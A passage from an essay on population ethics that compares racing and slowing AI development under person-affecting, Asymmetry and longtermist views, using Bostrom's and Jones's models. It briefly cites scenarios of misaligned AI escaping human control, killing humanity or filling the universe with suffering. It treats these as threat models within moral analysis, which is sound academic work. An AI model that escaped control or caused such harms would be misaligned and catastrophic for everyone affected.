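After ten years, people alive today account for 77% of the life-years at stake, close to the 80% that Shulman and Thornley calculate for Americans from real population data. After 50 years, they account for only 14%. Lewis concluded that a person who counts only present people should care mainly about risks in the near future, and should find the same $1 billion project less attractive if it starts in ten years. If most of the century's risk comes late, Lewis's estimate of $9,200 per life-year is too low.

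Delay reduces the loss from a dictatorship in the same way, so R changes only if A and E would arrive at different times. Suppose that AI would kill everyone in 10 years, but that a dictatorship with quality 0.8 would take 30 years to establish. The losses are 245 billion life-years from extinction and 25 billion from the dictatorship, so R is about 0.1 and racing looks even worse than before. Suppose instead that the dictatorship would start at once and extinction would come in 50 years. The losses are then 45 billion life-years from extinction and 64 billion from the dictatorship, so R is about 1.4 and racing is clearly better. If the dictatorship would start at once, racing is better whenever the extinction it risks is at least 30 years away.

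Most people who fear extinction from racing expect it much sooner than 50 years from now. But the example should worry anyone attracted to the view. Extinction in 50 years would kill 8 billion people, and racing ranks higher only because 5 billion of them haven't been born yet.

### The bomb with a long fuse

Lewis mentions a purer case, a bomb set to go off in 1,000 years. Suppose it will kill everyone alive at that time, 8 billion people. On the present-only view, planting it is not wrong, because all its victims will be born later. Counting only the next 100 years gives the same answer. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 8 billion deaths count for less than a hundredth of one death today. At 1.5%, they count for roughly 2,500 deaths today.

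The argument that nobody is wronged by never being born does not apply to the bomb's victims, because they exist when it goes off. They have the same complaint as anyone else who is killed.

The same problem arises over periods much shorter than a thousand years. In one of tlevin's cases, an education official spends a year on a new kindergarten curriculum that reaches classrooms six years later. The five-year-olds who benefit weren't alive when the official did the work, so on the present-only view the work was worthless, though a curriculum for seven-year-olds would have been worthwhile. In another case, a hiker leaves broken glass on a trail and returns ten years later to see a child cut herself on it. The hiker is relieved to hear that she is eight, because on this view her injury doesn't count if she wasn't alive when the glass was left.

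The philosopher Michael Plant replied that these cases are objections to a weak version of the person-affecting view, not to the better ones. This is fair, and tlevin concedes that other versions escape the problem. Lukas Gloor, another commenter, thinks that people can reasonably choose to devote their altruism to those who exist or are sure to exist. Gloor separates this from a minimal morality of respecting other people's interests, which applies more widely. A defender could then say that planting the bomb breaks the minimal rules, and that the present-only view is only about whom to help. But a government that races is putting people's lives at risk rather than deciding whom to help, so the minimal rules would apply to racing as well.

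The more common fix is to count everyone who will exist no matter what we choose. Lewis notes that the bomb is a terrible harm on such a view, although the lives its victims' descendants would have led still don't count. But one reader pointed out that almost any large action changes who is conceived later, so this view counts hardly anyone in the distant future.

The repair also affects the comparison with dictatorship. On the present-only view, there is nothing wrong with an AI system that will impose a brutal dictatorship in 1,000 years, just as there is nothing wrong with the bomb. Someone who counts the bomb's victims has to count the dictatorship's too. If never being born is still no loss, counting them can bring R for a lasting dictatorship back to more than 4,000.

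## What longer lives from advanced AI do to the ranking

The calculations so far give people alive today the same 40 remaining years in the freer future and in the authoritarian one. If advanced AI could end ageing, 40 would be far too low. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that humanity should accept a delay of millions of years to make its future slightly safer. Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people who already exist and concludes nearly the opposite, that they should often accept a large risk of extinction to get superintelligence within their lifetimes.

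### The surgery analogy

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies sometimes make. A patient with severe heart disease will probably die within months without treatment. An operation could kill them today, but if it works they gain many healthy years. Bostrom argues that everyone alive is in a similar position, because everyone is already going to die, and about 170,000 people die every day.

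His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. A constant yearly risk *m* gives an expected remaining life of 1/*m*, which here is about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average life when

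(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The general version allows life to get better as well as longer. Let *m*₀ and *q*₀ be the yearly risk of death and the quality of life without superintelligence, and *m*₁ and *q*₁ the same things with it. Launching is then better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

Much smaller medical advances would still justify a lot of risk. If people had 60 years left instead of 40, the threshold would be one in three. If life also became twice as good, the threshold would be two in three.

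The threshold is a break-even ratio in which A is never building superintelligence. Never building it loses 1,360 of the 1,400 years, and extinction loses all 1,400, so on this view a permanent ban is 97% as bad as everyone dying.

### What waiting buys

People could also wait while safety research makes superintelligence less dangerous. In Bostrom's second model, the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed percentage *g* each year. Meanwhile, people keep dying at the old rate. The best time to wait is

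*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)], where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*),

and if this comes out negative, it's best to launch at once. For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7 years | 10% |
| 90% | under 2 years | 1% |

Long waits make sense only if the starting risk is very high and safety research moves at an intermediate speed. If research is very slow, waiting isn't worth the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

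The model overstates the harm of waiting because it uses a death rate of one person in 40 each year. The real rate is currently less than one in 100, since most people are young. With the even spread of ages used earlier, where everyone dies at 80, the best wait in the 5% row rises from 9 years to about 16.

Bostrom also considers discounting, which makes the extra centuries count for less and so usually favours waiting. At 3% a year, the wait in the 5% row rises from 9 years to 15, and the threshold for launching now, as opposed to never launching, falls from 97% to 44%. But if life after superintelligence would be much better than life today, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

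People may also value their first extra decades more than their last. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which the value of *x* years is proportional to *x* to the power 0.74. On this curve, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. This change alone lowers the 97% threshold only to 93%.

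Giving priority to the worst-off favours launching advanced AI sooner. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them would not live through a long wait. The exception is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which life beyond about 70 adds little. This view would favour much longer waits, since the young could lose a full life and the old would gain little. Bostrom suspects that people hold it because old age now usually means bad health. Even so, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

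In his more realistic models, safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to test. The best plan is then usually to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

This plan matters for the dispute over racing, because a country can't easily pause at that stage if a rival is about to overtake it. Bostrom considers a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its own lead, but notes that today's leads are only a few months. He also warns that a pause could move AI development to less cooperative states, or require an enforcement system that makes the world more totalitarian. Either would raise the chance of A. He doesn't model which country leads, and he leaves the value of future generations to later work.

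### Shared and withheld medicine

The calculations below extend Bostrom's model to rival futures, but they are not his. Let life under A have quality 0.8, as before, and life today have quality 1. The ranking then depends on whether the authoritarian regime shares the medicine.

| Outcome | Remaining years | Quality | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freer future | 1,400 | 1 | 1,400 |
| Authoritarian future, medicine shared | 1,400 | 0.8 | 1,120 |
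| Superintelligence never built | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Authoritarian future, medicine withheld | 40 | 0.8 | 32 |
| Extinction | 0 | – | 0 |

On these numbers, a dictatorship that shares the medicine is worth 28 times as much to people alive today as a free world that never builds superintelligence. This should trouble anyone who counts only present people and hopes to avoid both A and E by banning superintelligence forever.

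If the regime shares the medicine, R is still 0.2, because everyone's life is 35 times as long in both F and A. In the standard gamble, slowing is worth 1,260 years and racing 1,176. If the regime withholds the medicine, R is 0.98, because its subjects lose nearly as much as they would by dying today. Slowing is then worth 716 years and racing 850, so racing ranks higher.

However, discounting has a large effect on the second result.

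| Assumptions | R if medicine is shared | R if medicine is withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Discounting at 1.5% | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Discounting at 3% | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Discounting at 5% | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Discounting at 3%, with diminishing returns | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Racing is better only if R is above 0.5, which in the withheld column requires a discount rate below about 4%. Adding Bostrom's diminishing returns makes slowing better even at 3%. If life in F would also be twice as good as life today, R in the last row rises to 0.67 and racing is better again.

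Nobody knows what a regime would do with the medicine. A treatment might be cheap to produce once AI has discovered it, and sharing it would make the regime more popular. But a ruler with AI police has less need to be popular, and deciding who lives for centuries would be a powerful way to reward loyalty. Without discounting, racing is better if the chance that the regime shares the medicine is below about 61%. With a 3% discount rate, racing is better only if that chance is below about 15%. A regime might also treat only its own citizens. If China gave the medicine to its 1.4 billion people and nobody else, R would be 0.84 without discounting.

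Longer lives also make present people care much more about how long a dictatorship lasts. Earlier, a regime with quality 0.3 that collapsed after 40 years had an R of 0.70 on the present-only view. If the regime shares the medicine, R falls to 0.02, because its subjects live another 1,360 years in freedom. A regime whose quality fell from 0.8 to 0.2 after 40 years had an R of 0.20, because present people died before the worst of it. With shared medicine they live through it, and R rises to 0.78. In both cases, the present-only verdict on the standard gamble changes and now matches the longtermist one.

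If life under the regime is worse than death, sharing the medicine makes things worse because it prolongs that life. At a quality of −0.5, R is 1.5 if people get the medicine and live 1,400 years, and about 1.01 if they don't and live 40.

### The cost of delay

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years, or almost 8% of those now alive. Racing in the standard gamble adds a 10% chance of extinction, or 800 million expected deaths. If AI medicine would have saved everyone who dies during a ten-year delay, waiting leads to nearly as many expected deaths as the extra risk.

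Suppose racing would bring the medicine immediately and slowing would postpone it. If the regime shares the medicine, slowing leads by 84 years per person before the delay is counted. Each year of delay reduces that lead by about nine years, so racing becomes better if the delay exceeds about nine and a half years.

However, if the United States slowed down and China didn't, Chinese AI might discover the treatments about as soon as American AI would have. If China shared them, the delay would affect only the half of slowing's outcomes that lead to F. Even with a ten-year delay there, slowing would be worth about 1,210 years and racing 1,176. So two popular arguments for speed conflict. If China will never pause, an American pause won't delay the medicine for long, unless China keeps it to itself.

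A permanent ban would be much worse than a delay. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and predicts that a pause now would scare off investors and that AI might not recover. With shared medicine, a 7% chance that slowing down led to a permanent ban would cancel the advantage of slowing down. But the ban would have to cover the whole world, so someone sure that China would keep developing AI has little reason to fear it.

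### Jones on money and longer lives

Economists have asked similar questions about wealth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. For the average American, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, so a 1% risk of death is as bad as losing about 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so it's worth using the AI. People value their lives more as they get richer, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

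How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as they get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing (economists call this log utility), people should accept a 1% yearly risk of extinction and use the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer and face a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. If the yearly risk were 2%, they shouldn't use the AI at all. Many economists think the benefit of extra money shrinks faster than log utility implies. They measure how fast with a number called γ, which is 1 for log utility. If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is 1%, people should stop after four and a half years, having faced a total risk of 4%.

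Jones's second model has a single extinction risk, taken at the start. It gives the highest risk worth accepting:

| What AI brings | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% yearly growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

In these models, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because wellbeing has a ceiling. But extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. In an interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, published by the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones said that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person.

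Jones's model also gives a value for R, though he doesn't discuss dictatorship. With γ at 2, a regime that keeps the wealth from AI for itself and lowers its subjects' quality of life by a fifth gives an R of about 0.23 if it shares the medicine and 0.43 if it doesn't. Slowing is better in both cases. Withholding the medicine does less harm than in Bostrom's undiscounted model because Jones discounts the future and assumes that life expectancy only doubles, from 100 years to 200.

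Caring more about the future doesn't always make people more cautious in this model. With γ at 2 and a much lower discount rate, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. The result would disappear if food or space limited the population.

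In his 2025 paper on spending to make AI safer, Jones compares AI risk to Covid-19, when the United States faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% and gave up about 4% of GDP. Spending at least 1% of GDP to reduce AI risk was worthwhile in 65% of his simulations.

In the main version, spending the recommended 15.8% of GDP a year lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. If similar efforts could remove a third of the risk that racing adds, δ/α in the standard gamble would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. Racing would then be the better choice against the regime that withholds the medicine, where R is 0.43, but not against a regime where R is 0.2.

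### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Bostrom says in a footnote that his extinction risk can also stand for the share of humanity that superintelligence is expected to kill. One reader found this alarming. Suppose someone could give 3% of people 1,400 more years by killing the other 97% today. The average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, so this counts as an improvement under the simple model, although nearly everyone would call it an atrocity. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% chance of extinction is even worse than killing 97% of people, since the survivors could have children.

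Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also said that killing people may be different from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers are the same. The reader answered that high risks also come out as acceptable in the later models, such as the 32% in the table above.

Bostrom is right about what the simple model shows. But the objection also applies to the standard gamble if we count only the years that people alive today would live. Racing's extra 10% chance of extinction is then exactly as bad as killing 800 million people for certain. Jones admits that his model makes the same assumption and that many people instinctively consider extinction worse.

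Other readers thought the paper suited people over 60 with cancer better than it suited humanity. Age does make a big difference to the best launch date. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then under Bostrom's formula someone with five years left should launch immediately and someone with 70 years left should wait about 17 years. The 17-year figure is probably too low, because children are unlikely to die in the next few decades. Bostrom agrees that the young should usually prefer a later launch. Older people's love for their grandchildren might be a reason to wait longer, but he thinks younger people's love for their parents and grandparents roughly cancels it out.

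Superintelligence might also fail to deliver the medicine. If the regime would withhold any medicine, then without discounting, racing is better as long as F has about a 2% chance of producing it. At a 3% discount rate, F needs about a 76% chance, which is high for treatments that nobody has invented.

Life-extending medicine might also arrive without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this would favour much longer waits. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. Critics complained that he never estimates how likely this is, even though he models safety progress in great detail. He replied that longevity research has made slow progress so far and that very few people sign up for cryonics, which preserves people after death in the hope of reviving them later. That may be true, but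 without an estimate it's hard to know how far to trust the model's result in favour of launching early.

Finally, living people care about more than their own lifespans. They also want their children to grow up and the world to go on. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström doesn't cite a survey, but the guess is plausible. Bostrom says he wouldn't defend the present-only view as the whole truth, and is exploring its implications because it may be part of a better view.

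Even a modest concern for future generations changes the results a lot. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date for present people is about 9 years away. It gives them 774 years of life on average and a 32% risk of extinction. If they gave up a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16%.

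Concern for humanity's survival can also change whether racing is better than slowing, since humanity survives under A. At a 3% discount rate and with the medicine withheld, slowing becomes better if people care about humanity's survival at least 11% as much as they care about their own long lives in F. Without discounting, the threshold rises to 95%.

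## The ranking when future suffering counts but missing happiness does not

Most people who see no loss in a happy person never being born still think it wrong to create someone who will be miserable. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the *Asymmetry*. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) applies it to a choice between creating nobody and creating some extra people, with no effect on anyone else. We ought not to create them if their lives would certainly be bad, and we may create them, but don't have to, if their lives would certainly be good.

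The usual argument for the Asymmetry, like the argument for the present-only view, is based on who has a complaint. Someone who is never created has none, but someone created to suffer is a victim of whoever created them, even if they are born 200 years from now.

Thornley gives a case that explains why so many defenders of person-affecting views count bad lives. Nikita can prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives, but doing so would make people who will exist anyway slightly worse off. If the welfare of the extra people doesn't matter at all, only that small loss counts and Nikita acts wrongly by preventing their creation, which is very hard to believe.

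### How a dictatorship can rank below extinction

Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate is 10¹⁴ future people. If 1% of them had bad lives under A, there would be a trillion bad lives, or 125 for each person alive today. If each bad life lasted 70 years at a quality of −0.5, they would total −35 trillion life-years. In extinction, people alive today would lose only 320 billion life-years.

If nobody in F had a bad life, R would be about 110, and racing would be far better than slowing in the standard gamble. With 125 bad lives per living person, A falls below extinction once the average quality of those lives is under about −0.004, which is barely worse than never existing. This is true even if the other 99% of future people under A live wonderfully, provided their happiness gives us no reason to create them.

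### Why the same reasoning counts against a free future

A free society would have some miserable people too. If 0.1% of future lives under F were bad, there would be 100 billion bad lives, or 12.5 for each person alive today. Together they would count for minus 3.5 trillion life-years, so extinction would be better than both F and A.

Extinction ranks above F once more than about one future life in 11,000 is bad. In today's population, that would be about 730,000 people. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes the lives of most of North Korea's 26 million people as filled with misery. If just 3% of North Koreans have lives that are worse than nothing, the world is already past the threshold.

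In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) discusses a version of this problem from Nils Holtug. The last few people on Earth must decide whether to have children. Some of their billions of descendants would be miserable, and the happiness of the others would not count, so it seems they should let humanity die out. In 1958 R. N. Smart raised a similar problem for negative utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the least suffering. On that view, it seems right to use a weapon that would painlessly kill everyone. The Asymmetry is less extreme because it can give full weight to the happiness of people who already exist, but with enough future people, that happiness makes little difference to the ranking.

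The philosopher Knutsson doesn't think people's dislike of extinction is good evidence against the Asymmetry. When people imagine humanity dying out, they also think about lost knowledge, traditions and cultural diversity, and they may mind losing those things without thinking we have a reason to create happy people. This is a fair reply, but knowledge and culture would still have to matter enough to outweigh 100 billion bad lives.

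A blunter solution is to declare extinction the worst possible outcome. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, worries that extinction would then count as worse than survival even when survival makes life much worse for many people. In the dispute over racing, this rule would rank every authoritarian future above extinction, however many people the regime tortured.

### Mixed Addition

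A better solution is to let good lives justify some bad ones. In a case that Thomas calls Mixed Addition, we can create either nobody or three people. Eve and Cain would have good lives, at level 10, and Abel would have a slightly bad one, at −1. Abel would have a complaint if we created him, but nobody would have one if we created no one. So the argument from complaints seems to imply that we should not create them.

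Thomas doesn't find this compelling. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert between reasons that require us to act and reasons that merely justify acting. Eve's and Cain's happiness doesn't require us to create the three people, but it can make creating them permissible despite Abel's complaint.

Thomas gives an argument for this modification, which might otherwise look ad hoc. Suppose we could create only Eve, and a coin toss decides how her life goes. If the coin lands heads or tails, she gets a wonderful life, at level 100. If it lands on its edge, she gets a life at −1. Someone who only wants to minimise expected complaints must refuse to create her. Any child might turn out to have a bad life, so this rule would forbid having children at all.

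Suppose we could create three children, knowing that exactly one will have a slightly bad life but not which one. Each child faces a gamble with good prospects, like Eve's. As a group, the three are just like Eve, Cain and Abel. It would be odd to accept the gamble for each child and reject the group, so anyone who thinks it's fine to have children has a strong reason to accept Mixed Addition. The alternative is to reject both, and some philosophers think creating people is always wrong.

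Mogensen reaches a similar conclusion by comparing three outcomes. In the first, Afryea lives alone at welfare level 5. The second adds two people, Beom-seok and Csaba, both at level 1. If adding good lives is neutral, the second outcome is no worse than the first. In the third, the same three people exist, but Beom-seok is at −1 and Csaba at 5. The third has more total welfare than the second, so it is plausibly better. The third is therefore no worse than the first, even though it adds a bad life as well as a good one, so the good life must have cancelled out the bad one.

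Good lives can cancel good things in the same way. Suppose Afryea rises from 5 to 6, and Beom-seok comes into existence at level 1. This outcome is worse than both of them living at 5. If adding Beom-seok is neutral, both living at 5 is no better than Afryea living alone at 5. So the first outcome isn't better than Afryea living alone at 5 either, even though her gain seems to make it better. Mogensen concludes that someone who accepts the Asymmetry may struggle to say that humanity's survival would be better than extinction, even if every future life is worth living. If F is neither better nor worse than extinction, R has no clear value. Thomas avoids this by asking which option we ought to choose rather than which outcome is better.

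### Soft, hard and very hard views

Suppose that creating people with good lives would make an existing person slightly worse off. In one of Thomas's cases, Adam can live alone at level 10 or with Eve and Cain, with all three at level 9. *Soft* views permit either choice. *Hard* views require Adam to live alone, because new happy lives can't justify harming someone who would exist either way. Thornley adds *very hard* views, on which new happy lives can't justify creating bad lives either.

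Hard views fit the common belief that you should feed a starving child rather than create a happy one. But it is puzzling that Eve's and Cain's happiness could justify Abel's misery but not the loss of one point for Adam. Thomas doesn't choose between soft and hard views. The argument about having children counts only against very hard views.

In the standard gamble, let 1% of future lives be bad under A and 0.1% under F, with the same numbers as before.

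| View | Can new good lives justify new bad ones? | Can they justify harm to people alive today? | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | No | No | Racing |
| Hard | Yes | No | Slowing on narrow versions, racing on wide ones |
| Soft | Yes | Yes | Either is permissible |

On a very hard view, what matters is the expected number of bad lives, which is 550 billion with slowing and 360 billion with racing. Racing also causes 800 million more expected deaths among people alive today, but it avoids nearly 240 bad lives for each extra death.

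This is a weak argument for freedom because more than half of the reduction, 100 billion lives, comes from the 10% chance that nobody is left to suffer. On this view, racing would be better even if A had no more bad lives than F, and certain extinction would be better than either policy.

On a hard view, good lives can justify bad ones but not harm to people alive today. Slowing leads to nearly 10 trillion more good lives than racing, or about 50 for each extra bad one, which is enough to justify the bad ones. People alive today also do better under slowing, since they each lose the equivalent of 2.4 years if their country races. Slowing is therefore better on *narrow* versions of the view, which compare only how the same people would fare. *Wide* versions also count it as an improvement when better-off people exist in place of others. Racing is better on these versions because life in F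 is better.

On a soft view, the extra good lives that slowing creates can justify both the extra bad lives and any other harm it causes. But we are never required to create lives just because they would be good, so the extra good lives don't make slowing compulsory.

Neither hard nor soft views require extinction when nearly all future lives are good, but they can differ on whether it is permissible. Suppose we had to choose between F and killing everyone. On a hard view, the good lives in F offset the bad ones, and the 8 billion deaths remain as a reason against extinction. On the soft view that Thomas finds most natural, the bad lives outweigh the deaths, which gives a reason for extinction. The good lives cancel that reason but don't add a reason against extinction. Killing everyone would then be permissible, at least as far as welfare is concerned. Most people would see this as a serious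 objection to that view, and its defenders would presumably appeal to people's right not to be killed.

### How suffering-focused writers see tyranny

Some people who give special weight to suffering try to reduce *s-risks*, which are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* presents the Asymmetry as one of several moral views that support this work. The Asymmetry is fairly moderate, because it doesn't imply that relieving suffering matters more than making existing people happier.

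*'S-risks'*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a perpetual totalitarian dictatorship as a possible outcome worse than extinction, and suggests that a dictatorship that settled space could be worse still. But 80,000 Hours also guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction. If that is right, most of the authoritarian futures in the standard gamble are not worse than extinction.

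How much people suffer in the future depends heavily on who rules. The greatest worry in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is rulers who are certain they are right, hate their enemies and will use any means against them. The paper attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, 30% to other authoritarian regimes and less than 3% to democracies. Advanced AI could also let a fanatic punish people indefinitely.

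The essay reports a survey of 1,084 people about eternal punishment. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% said that if hell didn't exist we should create it, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19–25%. The samples from each country were small, and giving a survey answer is very different from acting on it. Still, a ruler who did act on these answers would produce the 1% of bad lives assumed above. The American and British figures also suggest that the danger would remain even if a democracy built the most powerful AI first.

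Some dictators are not fanatics, and a commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that someone who merely wants to conquer the world has no reason to make people suffer forever. But if one authoritarian future in ten were fanatical, and a tenth of the lives in it were bad, the average share of bad lives in A would be 1% even if nobody had a bad life in the other nine.

The essay concludes that an AI that does exactly what a fanatical owner wants may produce a worse future than one that escapes human control. This supports giving high priority to avoiding authoritarian rule. The essay recommends controls on computing power, better security at AI companies and safeguards against coups, rather than a race to build AI. These measures could make tyranny less likely without adding much extinction risk.

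People who work on s-risks also generally reject trying to cause extinction. One reason is that an attempt might fail and leave the survivors in a poorer and more violent world. Another is that most people want humanity to survive, and those who want to reduce suffering will achieve more by cooperating with them. The Center on Long-Term Risk also considers the argument that we may be wrong about ethics and that survival gives people time to find out. It replies that the extra time helps only if people with humane values stay in control, which a permanent tyranny might prevent.

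Knutsson, in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, thinks it especially hard to justify exposing someone to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent. This counts against risking the lives of people alive today, but also against leaving future people to live under a cruel regime.

Someone who rejects extinction as a way of preventing suffering might also refuse to count the suffering it prevents as a benefit of racing. In the standard gamble, racing would still avoid 90 billion bad lives by making F more likely and A less likely. On a very hard view, this easily outweighs 800 million deaths. Here the argument does depend on freedom, and on the assumption that a free society would have far fewer miserable people.

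### What extinction would leave behind

If AI kills everyone, suffering may continue, contrary to what we have assumed so far. *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* notes that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from ours, could wipe out humans without causing vast suffering, or could fill the universe with it. The AI might run huge numbers of digital minds, some of which might be able to suffer.

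In a written debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), one contributor struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that left "only charred ruins, without even AI survivors". Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause on AI, thought that such survivors probably wouldn't matter morally. He put the chance that superintelligent AI wipes out the whole biosphere this century at about 90% unless there is a well-enforced moratorium.

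Suppose the AI's civilisation contained 10¹⁴ minds, as many as the human future would have. On a very hard view, slowing becomes better if more than about 1.9% of those minds have bad lives. If nearly all of them have good lives, racing is still better on very hard views, and is now also better on the simplest soft and hard views. Slowing then leads to more bad lives than racing, and no longer leads to more good lives that could justify them.

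If animal farming continues and most farmed animals have bad lives, F and A both contain far more suffering than human lives alone would account for, while human extinction would end farming. People were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat by 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. At that rate, with 10 billion human lives per century, people would kill 700 animals for every human life.

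Extinction wouldn't necessarily help wild animals. If an AI killed only humans, the animals would live as they do now, with nobody to relieve their suffering. An AI that destroyed the biosphere would end any suffering they have, along with any happiness. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who took part in Tremlett's debate and accepts the Asymmetry, isn't sure we should want to save wild animals, because their lives may be bad on average. But surviving humans might spread wildlife to other planets, which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists as a possible cause of vast suffering.

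## The ranking when future people count only if they will exist

The usual way to defend the present-only view against the example of the bomb with a long fuse is to also count future people who will exist whatever we choose. This seems to suit the dispute over racing. Humanity has a long future in both F and A, so people born in 2200 would count when we compare those two. Extinction would prevent later people from existing, which this view doesn't treat as a loss. But the people born in F would not be the same individuals as those born in A.

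### Why F and A would contain different people

Everyone comes from one particular egg and sperm, so a couple who conceive a month later have a different child. A change of regime affects where people live, whom they marry and when they have children, so within a few generations F and A would probably have no newborns in common. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even choices as trivial as when to go shopping tend to change who exists in the far future.

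Consider a woman born under the authoritarian regime in 2120. The police read her messages and she can't vote, but she has friends, good health and work she likes, and her life has quality 0.8. If the free side had won, her grandparents would never have met and she wouldn't have existed, so she can't say that the regime's victory made her worse off.

Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. *The Subject of Harm in Non-Identity Cases* (Johansson 2018) describes a typical case, in which someone creates a person with a low but positive level of wellbeing when they could have created a different, much happier person. There seem to be strong reasons against doing this, but it is hard to say what they are, since nobody ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

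Counting only people who will exist whatever we choose, a view that Thornley calls *necessitarianism*, is almost the same as counting only present people.

*Actualism* counts everyone who actually exists or will exist. On some versions, which choice is right depends on which one we make. If A comes about, its later people count, and most of them have good lives that they would not have had under F, so A looks right. If F comes about, F looks right for the same reason. These versions therefore offer little guidance to a government that hasn't decided yet.

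### What narrow views say

Narrow views compare a person only with that same person in the other outcome, so later people under A have no complaint if their lives are worth living. The only people who can count against A are those alive today and later people whose lives are so bad that they would have been better off never existing. If no later lives are that bad, R is 0.2, and slowing is better in the standard gamble.

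The philosopher David Boonin accepts this kind of result. He argues that it is permissible to create either a person with a very good life or a different person whose life is much worse but still worth living. Thomas mentions in support that it doesn't seem wrong to breed a horse instead of having a child, even though good horse lives contain less welfare than good human ones.

But Risberg, in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, shows that Boonin's argument justifies too much, because it also implies that we may create someone whose life is *not* worth living when we could have created someone happy instead. Applied to the three futures, the argument would excuse a regime that tortured all its later subjects, provided they were different people from those who would have lived in freedom.

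Others try to explain what is wrong with A without implying that we have reason to create happy people. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that we have moral reasons to prevent bad things but none to promote good ones. Pummer thinks we can be required to create lives with less suffering, even when all the possible lives are worth living. On views like these, the fear and imprisonment in the lives of A's later subjects count against A even if their lives are good overall. If A were merely duller than F, with fewer opportunities and less great art, these views would give us much less reason to avoid it.

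### Wide views and Thomas's rule

Wide views solve the problem by treating different people as counterparts, as if they were one person whose life could go well or badly. In one of Thornley's cases, we can create either Healthy, at welfare level 100, or Unhealthy, at welfare level 1. Narrow views permit either choice, but wide views require us to create Healthy.

Meacham develops a view of this kind in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*. It pairs up as many people as possible between two outcomes, first pairing people who exist in both with themselves and then pairing the rest with each other. Thomas has doubts about Meacham's way of choosing the pairs because it is inconsistent over time. He suggests treating every such pairing as equally likely to be correct, which in practice means comparing averages.

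Wide views give up an idea that attracted people to person-affecting views, that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody. Most defenders of these views believe that existing isn't better for Healthy than never existing, and creating Healthy certainly isn't better for Unhealthy.

Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, deals with this by saying that causing someone to exist can benefit them. His principles are also called wide, but they work differently. If existing is a benefit, extinction withholds it from an enormous number of people, and the ranking presumably moves back towards the total view's.

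Thomas's *wide, hard* view keeps the loss from extinction small. It is hard in the sense that good new lives can't justify harming people who will exist anyway. In a talk on the paper, Thomas called this probably the most popular type of view. To compare two options, add up:

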